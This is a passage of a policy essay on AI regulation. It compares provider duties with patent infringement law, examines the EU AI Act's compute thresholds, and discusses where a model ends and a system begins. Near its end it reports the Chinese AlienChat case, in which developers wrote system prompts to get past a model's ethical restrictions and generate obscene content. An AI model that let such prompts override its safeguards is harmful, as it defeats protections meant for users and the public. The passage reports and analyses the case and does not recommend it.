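For AI, this suggests a broad definition of a general-purpose model, light duties for every provider of such a model, and heavy duties only for models that warrant them on closer assessment. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models roughly follows this approach, with extra duties for systemic-risk models. Firms have less reason to dispute the definition if meeting it brings only light duties.

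The second stage is harder to run for AI than for patents. A patent examiner already has the application and must check it for novelty and inventiveness anyway. An AI regulator must find the models and hire people who can assess them. Without those people, the regulator can't apply the finer test, and every provider ends up with the light duties.

### When several companies share the act

AI products usually involve several companies, so patent infringement law is a more useful guide than the eligibility cases, which concern a single applicant. Infringement law deals with people who each contribute part of a forbidden act.

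The U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* (2002) covers people who contribute to an infringement as well as those who commit it. Someone who "actively induces" infringement is liable as an infringer. Selling a material part of the invention, knowing it to be specially made or adapted for infringement, is contributory infringement. This does not cover staple goods "suitable for substantial noninfringing use".

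A patent might cover a coffee machine combined with an unusually shaped pod. A company that knowingly makes pods for unlicensed copies of the machine could be liable if the pods fit nothing else. A company that sells coffee to the pod maker would not be liable, because coffee has many other uses.

Inducement of patent infringement has three elements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another person must directly infringe the patent, the defendant must take active steps to encourage the infringement, and the defendant must know both about the patent and that the encouraged acts infringe it. A June 2026 Supreme Court decision about the drug Vascepa made the second element, active encouragement, harder to prove.

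Hikma, a generic drug company, had defeated Amarin's patents on the original use and sought approval for that use alone. Its label left out the heart treatment, as US law allows. The industry calls this a skinny label. Doctors could still prescribe the generic drug to heart patients. Amarin sued for inducement, pointing out that Hikma's label did not disclaim the heart use, that Hikma called its product "generic Vascepa", and that its press releases cited sales figures for both uses.

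The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because Amarin had to allege affirmative steps designed to encourage infringement. Omissions and vague statements did not count, even if a doctor might read more into the press releases. Bloomberg Government's *High Court’s ‘Skinny Label’ Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) notes that the ruling could also help technology companies facing inducement claims.

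Another difficulty arises when no single party performs every step of a patented method. Akamai held the exclusive licence to a method of delivering web content quickly. Its competitor Limelight carried out many of the steps but left its customers to tag the content, according to ABA Journal's *No liability for induced infringement when company and customer split patented steps*. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected Akamai's claim that Limelight had induced infringement. Carrier explains in *Limelight v. Akamai* that such a claim requires a single party that would be liable for performing every step, and there was none.

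The Federal Circuit closed much of this gap in August 2015 by expanding when one company is responsible for steps that another performs. According to Ropes & Gray's *En Banc Federal Circuit Defines the Rule of Divided Infringement* (2015), a company is responsible if it directs or controls the other party, or if the two form a joint enterprise. Control includes making participation in an activity conditional on performing the steps, while also setting how or when the other party performs them. The summary in Justia's *Akamai Techs., Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc* (2015) reports that the jury had evidence that Limelight did both. Customers could not use its network without tagging and serving their content, and Limelight set how or when they did so.

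The triage firm is in much the same position as Limelight, because a nurse can use the assistant only by filling in the firm's form as the firm instructs. Under a similar rule for AI, the firm would be responsible for a form that cuts off the end of the nurse's notes. The model provider usually wouldn't be responsible, because it tells customers how to format a request but doesn't require anyone to sort patients as a condition of using the model.

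### What a knowledge-based rule would require of a model provider

A general-purpose model resembles the coffee more than the pod. It has so many lawful uses that the exception for staple goods would almost always protect its provider from liability for contributing to a harmful one. The provider's main risk would be liability for inducing harmful uses.

A recent copyright case shows how little that can require. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the copyright statute has no equivalent of the patent provisions, but the Supreme Court has often borrowed from them. In March 2026 the Court decided whether Cox Communications, an internet provider, was liable for subscribers who infringed music copyrights. Over two years Cox had received at least 163,148 notices of infringement and had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court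 Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Cox. Cox was not liable merely because it knew about infringement and continued to provide the service. It would have been liable only if it had induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and it had done neither. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* notes that Cox had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and suspended services.

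Under the same rule, a model provider would only have to avoid promoting discriminatory hiring and avoid building a product suited to nothing else. It could ban such hiring in its usage policy, receive thousands of complaints about violations, suspend a few accounts and keep supplying the model. It would not have to test the model for bias or warn the recruitment firm about weaknesses it had found.

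Lawmakers could set a stricter standard by making knowledge enough for liability. Every complaint would then count against the provider, but the provider would have a reason not to look for problems. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but a company that never tests its model for bias is not necessarily avoiding the knowledge on purpose.

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of how models memorise their training data, mentions that legislators could adopt a rule of this kind, making AI providers liable only as contributors when users extract copyrighted text from a model. Since the Cox ruling, such a rule would expose US providers to far less liability than it would have appeared to in 2024. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the ruling to have "profound implications" for online businesses.

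More fundamentally, inducement and contributory infringement assign responsibility for someone else's wrong, but a hospital that uses a triage assistant has done nothing wrong. Testing and documentation duties also apply before any injury, when there is no infringer to encourage. Lawmakers could still adapt the idea by giving a model provider some of the duties for triage if it promotes its model to hospitals for that use. That seems sensible, but it would not address malware, because no respectable provider advertises its model for that purpose. For such risks, Reed and colleagues offer a better starting point than knowledge or encouragement. They propose basing each company's duties on what it contributes to a risk and what it can do to prevent it.

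### Where the comparison fails

People apply for patents because they want them, but firms usually want to avoid being regulated. A patent applicant has to pay a fee, describe the invention and satisfy an examiner. A firm can decide privately that it isn't the provider of a high-risk system, and the regulator may never find out. Patent lawyers also add technical detail to get a claim accepted, whereas a regulated firm may prefer to leave its product's purpose vague. Limelight and Hikma were trying to stay outside a rule, so they are better guides to how AI companies will behave than Flook or Alice.

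AI models also change more easily than patent claims. A patent claim is a fixed text that its owner can change only through a formal procedure, even if judges disagree about what it means. A model provider can quickly replace a model's parameters without changing the product's name, and a downstream modifier can train a copy to do things the original could not. Even if the parameters stay the same, a developer can connect the model to a hospital's records or let it run commands on a computer. A regulator's assessment may therefore be out of date within months. AI rules need a way to decide when a change is large enough to require another assessment and who must carry it out, and patent eligibility law offers little guidance on either question.

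US patent law keeps basic tools free for everyone, whereas rules for general-purpose models place burdens on a basic tool because some dangers begin there. Applied directly to AI, the patent reasoning would imply that lawmakers should not regulate models, since duties on a model raise costs for thousands of later products, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

Shahshahani's objection to the patent reasoning, that generality increases the benefits along with the drawbacks, also applies here. A provider that fixes a security flaw in its model may spare every downstream firm from having to deal with it separately, but testing the model on emergency triage would be wasted effort for the recipe chatbot. Whether a provider should have a particular duty depends less on the model's breadth than on whether the fault in question would carry over into most of the products built on the model.

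Finally, an abstract idea does nothing until someone applies it. Benson and Tabbot's method of converting numbers could not run a train by itself. A file of model parameters is also inert, but the model needs much less additional work before it can have effects. Once it has a text box, a person can ask it for malware, and if it can also run commands, it may be able to use the malware. Nobody has to design a malware application first. Patent law can wait for the application because the idea is harmless until then. If an AI law waits until a company offers the model for a particular purpose, a user may already have supplied a purpose in a one-sentence prompt.

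### What the comparison predicts about avoidance

When a duty depends on stated purpose, providers can be expected to follow the skinny-label pattern, excluding regulated uses in their terms while still supplying customers who have those uses. Hikma did this openly, under a statute designed to allow it. Evidence of this pattern in AI would be contracts that forbid use in hospitals or hiring, from providers that have customers in those sectors and make no effort to block them.

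If a duty falls on whoever completes the regulated product, firms will probably leave the last step to the customer, as Limelight did with tagging. A company could sell a tool that ranks any set of documents and let the chain of shops specify that the documents are CVs. One sign of this would be products that need only one more setting before they can be put to a regulated use. If duties depend on what a company knows, companies will have a reason to keep fewer records and ask their customers fewer questions.

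Courts may close such gaps, but slowly. Akamai sued Limelight in 2006, and the Federal Circuit settled the rule on divided steps nine years later. AI companies would have replaced their models many times in that period.

Patent law offers much less guidance on numerical thresholds, such as those based on training compute, because patent eligibility has never depended on a number. A firm can't get under a compute threshold by describing its model differently, though it might do so by changing how it trains the model or counts arithmetic operations.

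All these predictions assume that firms gain more by staying outside the rules than by complying with them, which may be wrong. A hospital has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms forbid hospital use, and some firms may want to advertise that they meet the high-risk requirements. If most providers accept their classification, or actually stop selling to regulated sectors, patent law is a poor guide to how AI companies respond to regulation.

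## When does a model count as general-purpose?

In the EU, the duties on model providers depend on the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) of the AI Act, which sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's guidelines add a threshold for training compute, and the Act itself uses a much higher one to identify models that carry extra duties. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

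### The definition in Article 3(63)

The definition covers only AI models. Article 3 of the Act defines 68 terms, but "AI model" is not one of them. That leaves open where a model ends and the system around it begins.

The model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform competently "a wide range of distinct tasks". These requirements overlap so much that it is hard to think of a model that would meet one and fail the other. Neither includes a method for counting tasks. A model that translates between 100 languages performs thousands of tasks if each language pair counts separately, but only one if all translation counts as the same task. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, criticised the Commission for leaving "significant generality" undefined, which means companies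 still have to examine closely what their models can do.

A model can be general-purpose without being especially good. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models, those at or near the state of the art, as a subset of general-purpose models, because generality concerns the range of tasks a model can do, not how it compares with its rivals. The study's definition includes large scale and training on unlabelled data. The EU AI Act mentions both but doesn't require them. It covers models "including where" they learn from a large amount of data through self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of raw data, such as the next word. A model that acquired a similar range of abilities another way would also count.

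It must also be possible to build the model into a variety of downstream systems. Because the word in the definition is "can", a model that its provider has so far used in only one product may still qualify.

The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping until their provider places them on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, under which the duties apply once the model reaches the market. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep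 in-house is out of scope. A company that trained a large model and used it only to choose its own European staff would therefore have trouble claiming the prototyping exception.

### Why the Commission chose a number

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission chose not to make the definition more precise by listing the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do. It thought these models and their uses varied too much for a precise list. It also wanted a test that was simple to check, because many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them.

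The Commission settled on an indicative test with two parts. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (speech or text, including computer code) or to generate images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does. It included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of visual content, although they usually have fewer uses than language models.

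The compute figure comes from another recital, which says that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. The Commission based the figure on the compute that developers typically use to train such a model. It proposed 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft and raised this to 10^23 in the final version, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that several models in its original sample had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but universities and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

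The final guidelines use eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives their training compute as 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on a judgment about which small models are typical, and a different sample could have made it several times higher or lower.

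Even the higher figure covers many models. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that had used that much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. On 1 May, its web page for them still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. At the end of July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update for clients, still gave the threshold as 10^23.

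### Working out the compute

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

> training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

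Suppose a company trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The result is below the threshold:

> 6 × 1 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

With 17 trillion tokens, the same model crosses it:

> 6 × 1 billion × 17 trillion = 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP

The model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with three times as many parameters would reach it with a third of the data, about 5.6 trillion tokens.

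Users would probably not notice any difference between the two versions of the one-billion-parameter model, but every numerical threshold separates some nearly identical cases. A more serious problem is that the first version, which has a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, appears to be general under the recital but not under the Commission's test. The recital is part of the Act but only helps to interpret it. The Commission's guidelines set out how it intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

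### Exceptions in both directions

The test is only indicative, so it can misclassify a model in either direction. A model's classification depends on whether it has significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks. The table shows how the European Commission applies this to some of its own examples.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
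|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Small language model that can do few tasks well | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Chess | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, if it can only play |
| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No, if it can only model weather |

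The exception is necessary for cases like the transcription model, which has used ten times the threshold compute and outputs text, but only transcribes speech. The Commission treats a model that generates songs from written lyrics the same way, since singing counts as speech. In another example, a sound-effects model can produce speech, but the speech becomes incoherent within a short conversation. This ability doesn't count towards generality, because the definition requires competence.

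A hospital could train a model on past emergency records to sort patients into five levels of urgency. Like the chess and weather models, it would not count as general-purpose, however much compute the hospital used. The triage assistant described earlier does a similar job for nurses, but it runs on a general-purpose model, so that model's provider has duties under the Act's chapter on models. The difference does not depend on how dangerous a wrong answer would be. A very large model that could only design proteins would also fall outside the chapter, even if some of the proteins were toxic.

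The Commission gives no example of the opposite exception, a model that falls below 10^23 FLOP but is still general. Such models are likely to become more common, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) and give it many of the larger model's abilities with much less compute. The provider of a small model that can chat, translate and write code reasonably well should not rely on the compute figure alone. But the guidelines describe these cases as exceptional, so a provider that calculates that its model falls below the threshold has little reason to check whether it is an exception.

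### The second tier: systemic risk

The Act imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market, for example by harming public health or security on a large scale. A model is classified this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

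Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model. By the same formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the Article 51 threshold.

The model might not stay below this threshold, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, that includes the first long training run, the generation of synthetic training data, and any fine-tuning before deployment. If the provider used a little over 10^24 FLOP on synthetic data and fine-tuning, the model would exceed the threshold.

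A provider must estimate the total training compute before the first long training run begins. The European Commission reasons that anyone training on this scale must reserve the computers beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must include it in its notification to the Commission, to two significant digits, and explain how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

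The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 52*, it must show that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. Its best argument is usually that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

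The European Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and that the safeguards are part of how the provider carries out its duties. It therefore will not accept the argument that safeguards have dealt with the risk. This seems right, since otherwise a provider could cite its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

The duties still apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties will have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

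The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Prighter, lists criteria for these decisions, including the model's parameters, training data, compute, and types of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions how many businesses and people use the model, how autonomously it can act, and which tools it can access. A modest model on hundreds of millions of phones might qualify because of its number of users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, have proposed a method for measuring this "reach".

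The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

So far, the Commission has not made designation a priority. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document had moved the criteria for designating models down the list of rules to be written. The Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII, but providers have little guidance beyond the annex on when it might do so.

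### A threshold that has not moved

The systemic-risk threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act in late November 2026. The amending law of July 2026, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, did not change it. Under Article 51, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the Act.

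The Commission has been under pressure to update the compute threshold for some time. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The article describes the threshold as a product of 2023 technology and reports that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

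The threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, but it is meant to identify "the most advanced models", a group that changes every year. The European Commission accepts that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of ability. As training budgets grow, more and more models will use over 10^25 FLOP without being close to the most advanced. Each of their providers will then have to take on the extra duties or persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, even though dozens of models will be in the same position.

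Raising the threshold would solve that problem but make another one worse, and no single compute figure can correct both. Better training methods and distillation allow developers to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a higher threshold would exclude more models that are highly capable. The Commission would then have to find and designate them one at a time.

### Measuring capabilities directly

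The definition is about what a model can do, so a regulator could test that. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Joint Research Centre, proposes such a test. A conference version, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, divides the abilities behind general performance into four domains: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

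Testers would use a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). An ordinary benchmark gives the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. ADeLe labels each question with how much of each ability it requires, so the results show how demanding a question the model can handle in each domain. Burden and colleagues then combine the four results into a single measure of generality. They try the method on existing models and recommend ways to choose a threshold.

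Whether a model counts as general-purpose depends heavily on how its scores are combined. If one model scores 3 out of 5 in each of four domains, and another scores 4 in three domains and 0 in the fourth, both average 3, but the first is more general in the ordinary sense. A rule based on the lowest score would separate them, but it could also exclude a broadly useful model because of one weak domain. How much generality is "significant" remains a policy choice. The framework makes that choice visible, which is better than leaving it to each provider's lawyers.

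A capability test would handle difficult cases better than a compute threshold. A transcription model would score badly outside a narrow area, while a capable distilled model would score well even if its developer had used little compute.

The main drawback of classifying models by capability tests is timing, because a provider can calculate compute before training starts but can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do. Even after training, the results depend on how testers phrase the questions and which tools they let the model use. According to Recital 111, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market. Providers that want to avoid regulation also have a reason not to look for their models' best performance. Tests cost money too, and for companies with small models, a test could cost more than the documentation duties it was supposed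 to spare them.

These drawbacks matter less for the most advanced models, which providers already have to evaluate. The Joint Research Centre has published a separate capability-based proposal for the second tier, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). Neither study binds the Commission, but it says in the guidelines that it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

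### Do compute thresholds favour some technologies over others?

EU lawmakers generally try to write technologically neutral rules, which do not favour one technology over another. The AI Act's original rules for systems fit this principle fairly well because they depend on what a system is for. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the compute thresholds depart from it. They doubt that high training compute is enough to make a model risky, or even necessary, and they expect it to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of both thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply AI models, were among the CERRE members that supported the project, though the authors alone are responsible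 for its conclusions.

The objection is that the indicative test favours one production method over another, even when the resulting models can do exactly the same things. If one company trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and another distils an equally good one with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, only the first passes the test.

In its guidelines, published four months before the CERRE paper, the European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable one available for now. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also promises to keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply without much trouble.

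This is a good answer for the first threshold. The legal definition remains neutral, and the number is only evidence of whether a model meets it. If the distilled model is in fact general, it is covered. Mistakes also matter fairly little, because the duties at this level are mostly documentation and a copyright policy. But a mistake is corrected only if someone examines the model, and the number is easy to check mainly for the provider, which knows how much data it used. An outsider who suspects that a model is misclassified may find it easier to test the model than to discover its training compute.

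The answer is weaker for the 10^25 threshold. That threshold is part of the Act and shifts the burden of proof onto the provider, and the duties that follow are much heavier. The companies can also afford more elaborate tests, so simplicity matters less. A compute threshold is still useful as an early warning, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Once training is over, there is much less reason to estimate the model's abilities from compute instead of measuring them.

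## Where does the model end and the system begin?

A regulator has to know what belongs to the model, whether it measures the model's training compute or tests its abilities. The triage assistant contains a general-purpose model, but it also has written instructions, a form, a screen and several settings. Any of these can change the answer a nurse sees.

### What depends on the boundary

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models one set of duties (Article 53) and providers of high-risk systems another (Article 16). Suppose the triage firm rewrites its instructions to the model. The firm remains a system provider if the instructions are part of the system, but if they are part of the model, it has changed someone else's model and may have taken on a model provider's duties as well. A component may also go untested if the firm and the model provider each believe it is part of the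 other's product.

The Act has no separate definition of "AI model". The closest it comes is Recital 97, which describes models as essential components of AI systems but says they "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The recital doesn't explain how to tell which parts of a finished product belong to the model.

To find a workable definition, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, 37 of which met their criteria, and manually searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Counting related terms, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" but only 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which adapted its own from a standard textbook,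 Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The academic search covered only work in English, so other traditions may be missing.

### How the OECD's definition changed

In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the world outside the system. A robot vacuum cleaner's map of a flat would be a model in this sense. The OECD had a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns the robot's sensor readings into instructions for its wheels.

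The OECD merged the two ideas in 2022. Its new diagram replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", but the accompanying text still described a representation of the environment. By 2024 it described a model as a core component of a system, "used to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs".

The OECD had trouble defining "model" because some AI doesn't represent its environment. A robot, for example, can learn by trial and error to turn left at a chair leg without representing the room. The OECD therefore widened the definition to include whatever makes such decisions. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2024 document ended up with five inconsistent descriptions of a model.

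The wider meaning suits language models better. After its first phase of training, a language model is arguably a representation of the text it learned from. Further training makes it more polite than that text, and so a less accurate representation of it, but people still call it a model.

The 2024 description makes a model harder to distinguish from a system, because a system also turns inputs into outputs. This mattered little to the OECD, which wrote that its definition of an AI system deliberately left liability aside, but it matters more in the EU, where lawmakers used much of the OECD's vocabulary in a statute that assigns duties.

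### A test for each component

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture. They count a system component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. They add the architecture because parameters can't produce anything without a specification of how to use them.

The weights, which are most of a model's parameters, are clearly part of the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the triage firm sends with every nurse's note, is not. It can change the answers a great deal, but it is text that someone wrote. A retrieval database is part of the system but not the model, because it holds documents rather than trained parameters. Software searches it for relevant passages, such as the hospital's rules on chest pain, and adds them to the model's input. The temperature, which controls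 how much chance affects the choice of each word, is a setting, so it is not part of the model either.

Small trained add-ons are less obvious. Retraining all of a large model's parameters is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses this instead:

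> W + B × A

Multiplying B, a tall, narrow table, by A, a short, wide one, gives a table the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary retraining adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts only 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The developer can save B and A in a separate small file called an adapter.

Under the test, an adapter is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and is useless on its own. But it can be distributed separately. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a guide for lawyers, describes a Chinese copyright ruling on adapters for drawing the superhero Ultraman. The court ordered the defendant to stop offering them and to pay 30,000 yuan.

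Safety filters are the least settled case. Some are lists of forbidden words with no trained parameters, while others are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, requests for poison recipes. Sun and colleagues count a trained filter as part of the model "in some cases", yet elsewhere they call filters system-level components. Their reasoning about adapters suggests a better answer. They treat trained parts as one model when the parts work together on a single inference and can't do it separately. A trained filter can usually judge text by itself, whoever wrote it, so it is better regarded as a second, smaller model inside the same system.

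The table applies the test to the triage assistant, on the assumption that the firm has added a database of hospital protocols and used the model provider's servers to train an adapter on old triage notes.

| Component | In the triage assistant | Part of the general-purpose model? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The rented model | Yes | Model provider |
| LoRA adapter | Trained on old triage notes | Yes | Triage firm |
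| System prompt | Instructions and urgency scale | No | Triage firm |
| Retrieval database | Hospital protocols | No | Triage firm and hospital |
| Temperature | Low, so that answers vary less | No | Triage firm |
| Trained safety filter | Blocks dangerous requests | No, a separate model | Model provider |
| Form and screen | Cuts off notes after 500 characters | No | Triage firm |

The boundary between model and system therefore differs from the boundary between the two companies, because the firm controls one part of the model and the model provider controls one part of the system. A law that made the provider responsible for everything inside the model would make it responsible for an adapter that the firm trained on data the provider may never have examined. Training the adapter could make the firm a model provider if the change is large enough, but the test does not measure the size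 of the change.

The test also doesn't measure how much each component affects the assistant's behaviour. The firm could teach the assistant the hospital's urgency scale with a system prompt or an adapter, and nurses might not notice any difference. A firm that wanted to avoid a model provider's duties would choose the prompt. However, an engineer can usually apply the test by looking at the files, whereas measuring a component's effect takes experiments. Sun and colleagues think lawmakers should revise or drop the definition if it stops matching real differences in control.

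### Filters, agents and labels

Model providers often sell a model and its safety filters together. The AI Act encourages this because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risks, and the code of practice for these providers lists filtering inputs and outputs as a suitable measure. A company can therefore meet a duty attached to its model by adding something outside the model. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling should not change the company's status, and that the seller has a model provider's duties as long as the product contains a model.

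That seems right, but the boundary still matters when someone tests the product. Suppose a provider reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for malware. If the filter caught most of those requests, the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would refuse when someone runs a copy of its parameters without the filter.

A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it covers only a model or a wider system. OpenAI described what it had built and tested in a "model card" for GPT-3, but has called these documents "system cards" since GPT-4. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Chin and Holtman propose that each provider state in its documentation exactly what it considers part of its model, and Sun and colleagues support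 the proposal. This would help customers, but a provider could choose whichever definition makes its test results look best, so a regulator would need the power to reject that definition.

Renting access to a model also makes it harder to separate the model from the system. Sun and colleagues define a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration connecting them. The triage firm's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which is such an interface. Read literally, the definition would make every rented model a system. But Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market. A model offered through an API is best seen as both a model and a system, so the duties attached to the model still apply.

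AI agents are easier to classify, because an agent combines one or more models with memory, planning software and tools, which makes it a system. It is harder to say where that system ends. Suppose the triage firm lets its assistant read patients' records and order blood tests through the hospital's ordering software. The model is the same, but its mistakes now have direct effects. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of the system. If they are, the firm is responsible for ordering software that the hospital bought from someone else. If they are not, the firm could leave out of its safety documents the tool that makes the model's mistakes dangerous. One solution would be to count the connection to the ordering software, including the commands the agent may give, as part of the system, but not the ordering software itself.

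Under the AI Act, a model's access to tools can count towards classifying it as a systemic-risk model, so the Act does not treat tools as part of the system alone.

### AlienChat in Shanghai

Sun and colleagues use three disputes to show why the boundary between model and system matters. None of the disputes depended on a legal definition of "AI model", so they are weak evidence that better definitions would have changed the results. They do show which part of the technology the authority in each case chose to act on, and what it left alone.

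AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose users paid to chat with AI characters. Its developers connected it to another company's language model, hosted overseas, and released it in June 2023. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the developers promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the users who created them, and collected more than 3.6 million yuan in membership fees.

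Police detained two of the people behind the app in April 2024, after a user complained. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Examiners randomly sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) obscene. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

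The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. According to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they also claimed that they had changed the system to make conversations livelier and more emotional, not pornographic. The court instead relied on the system prompts, finding that the developers had written and modified them to get past the model's ethical restrictions. It also found that they had reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations.

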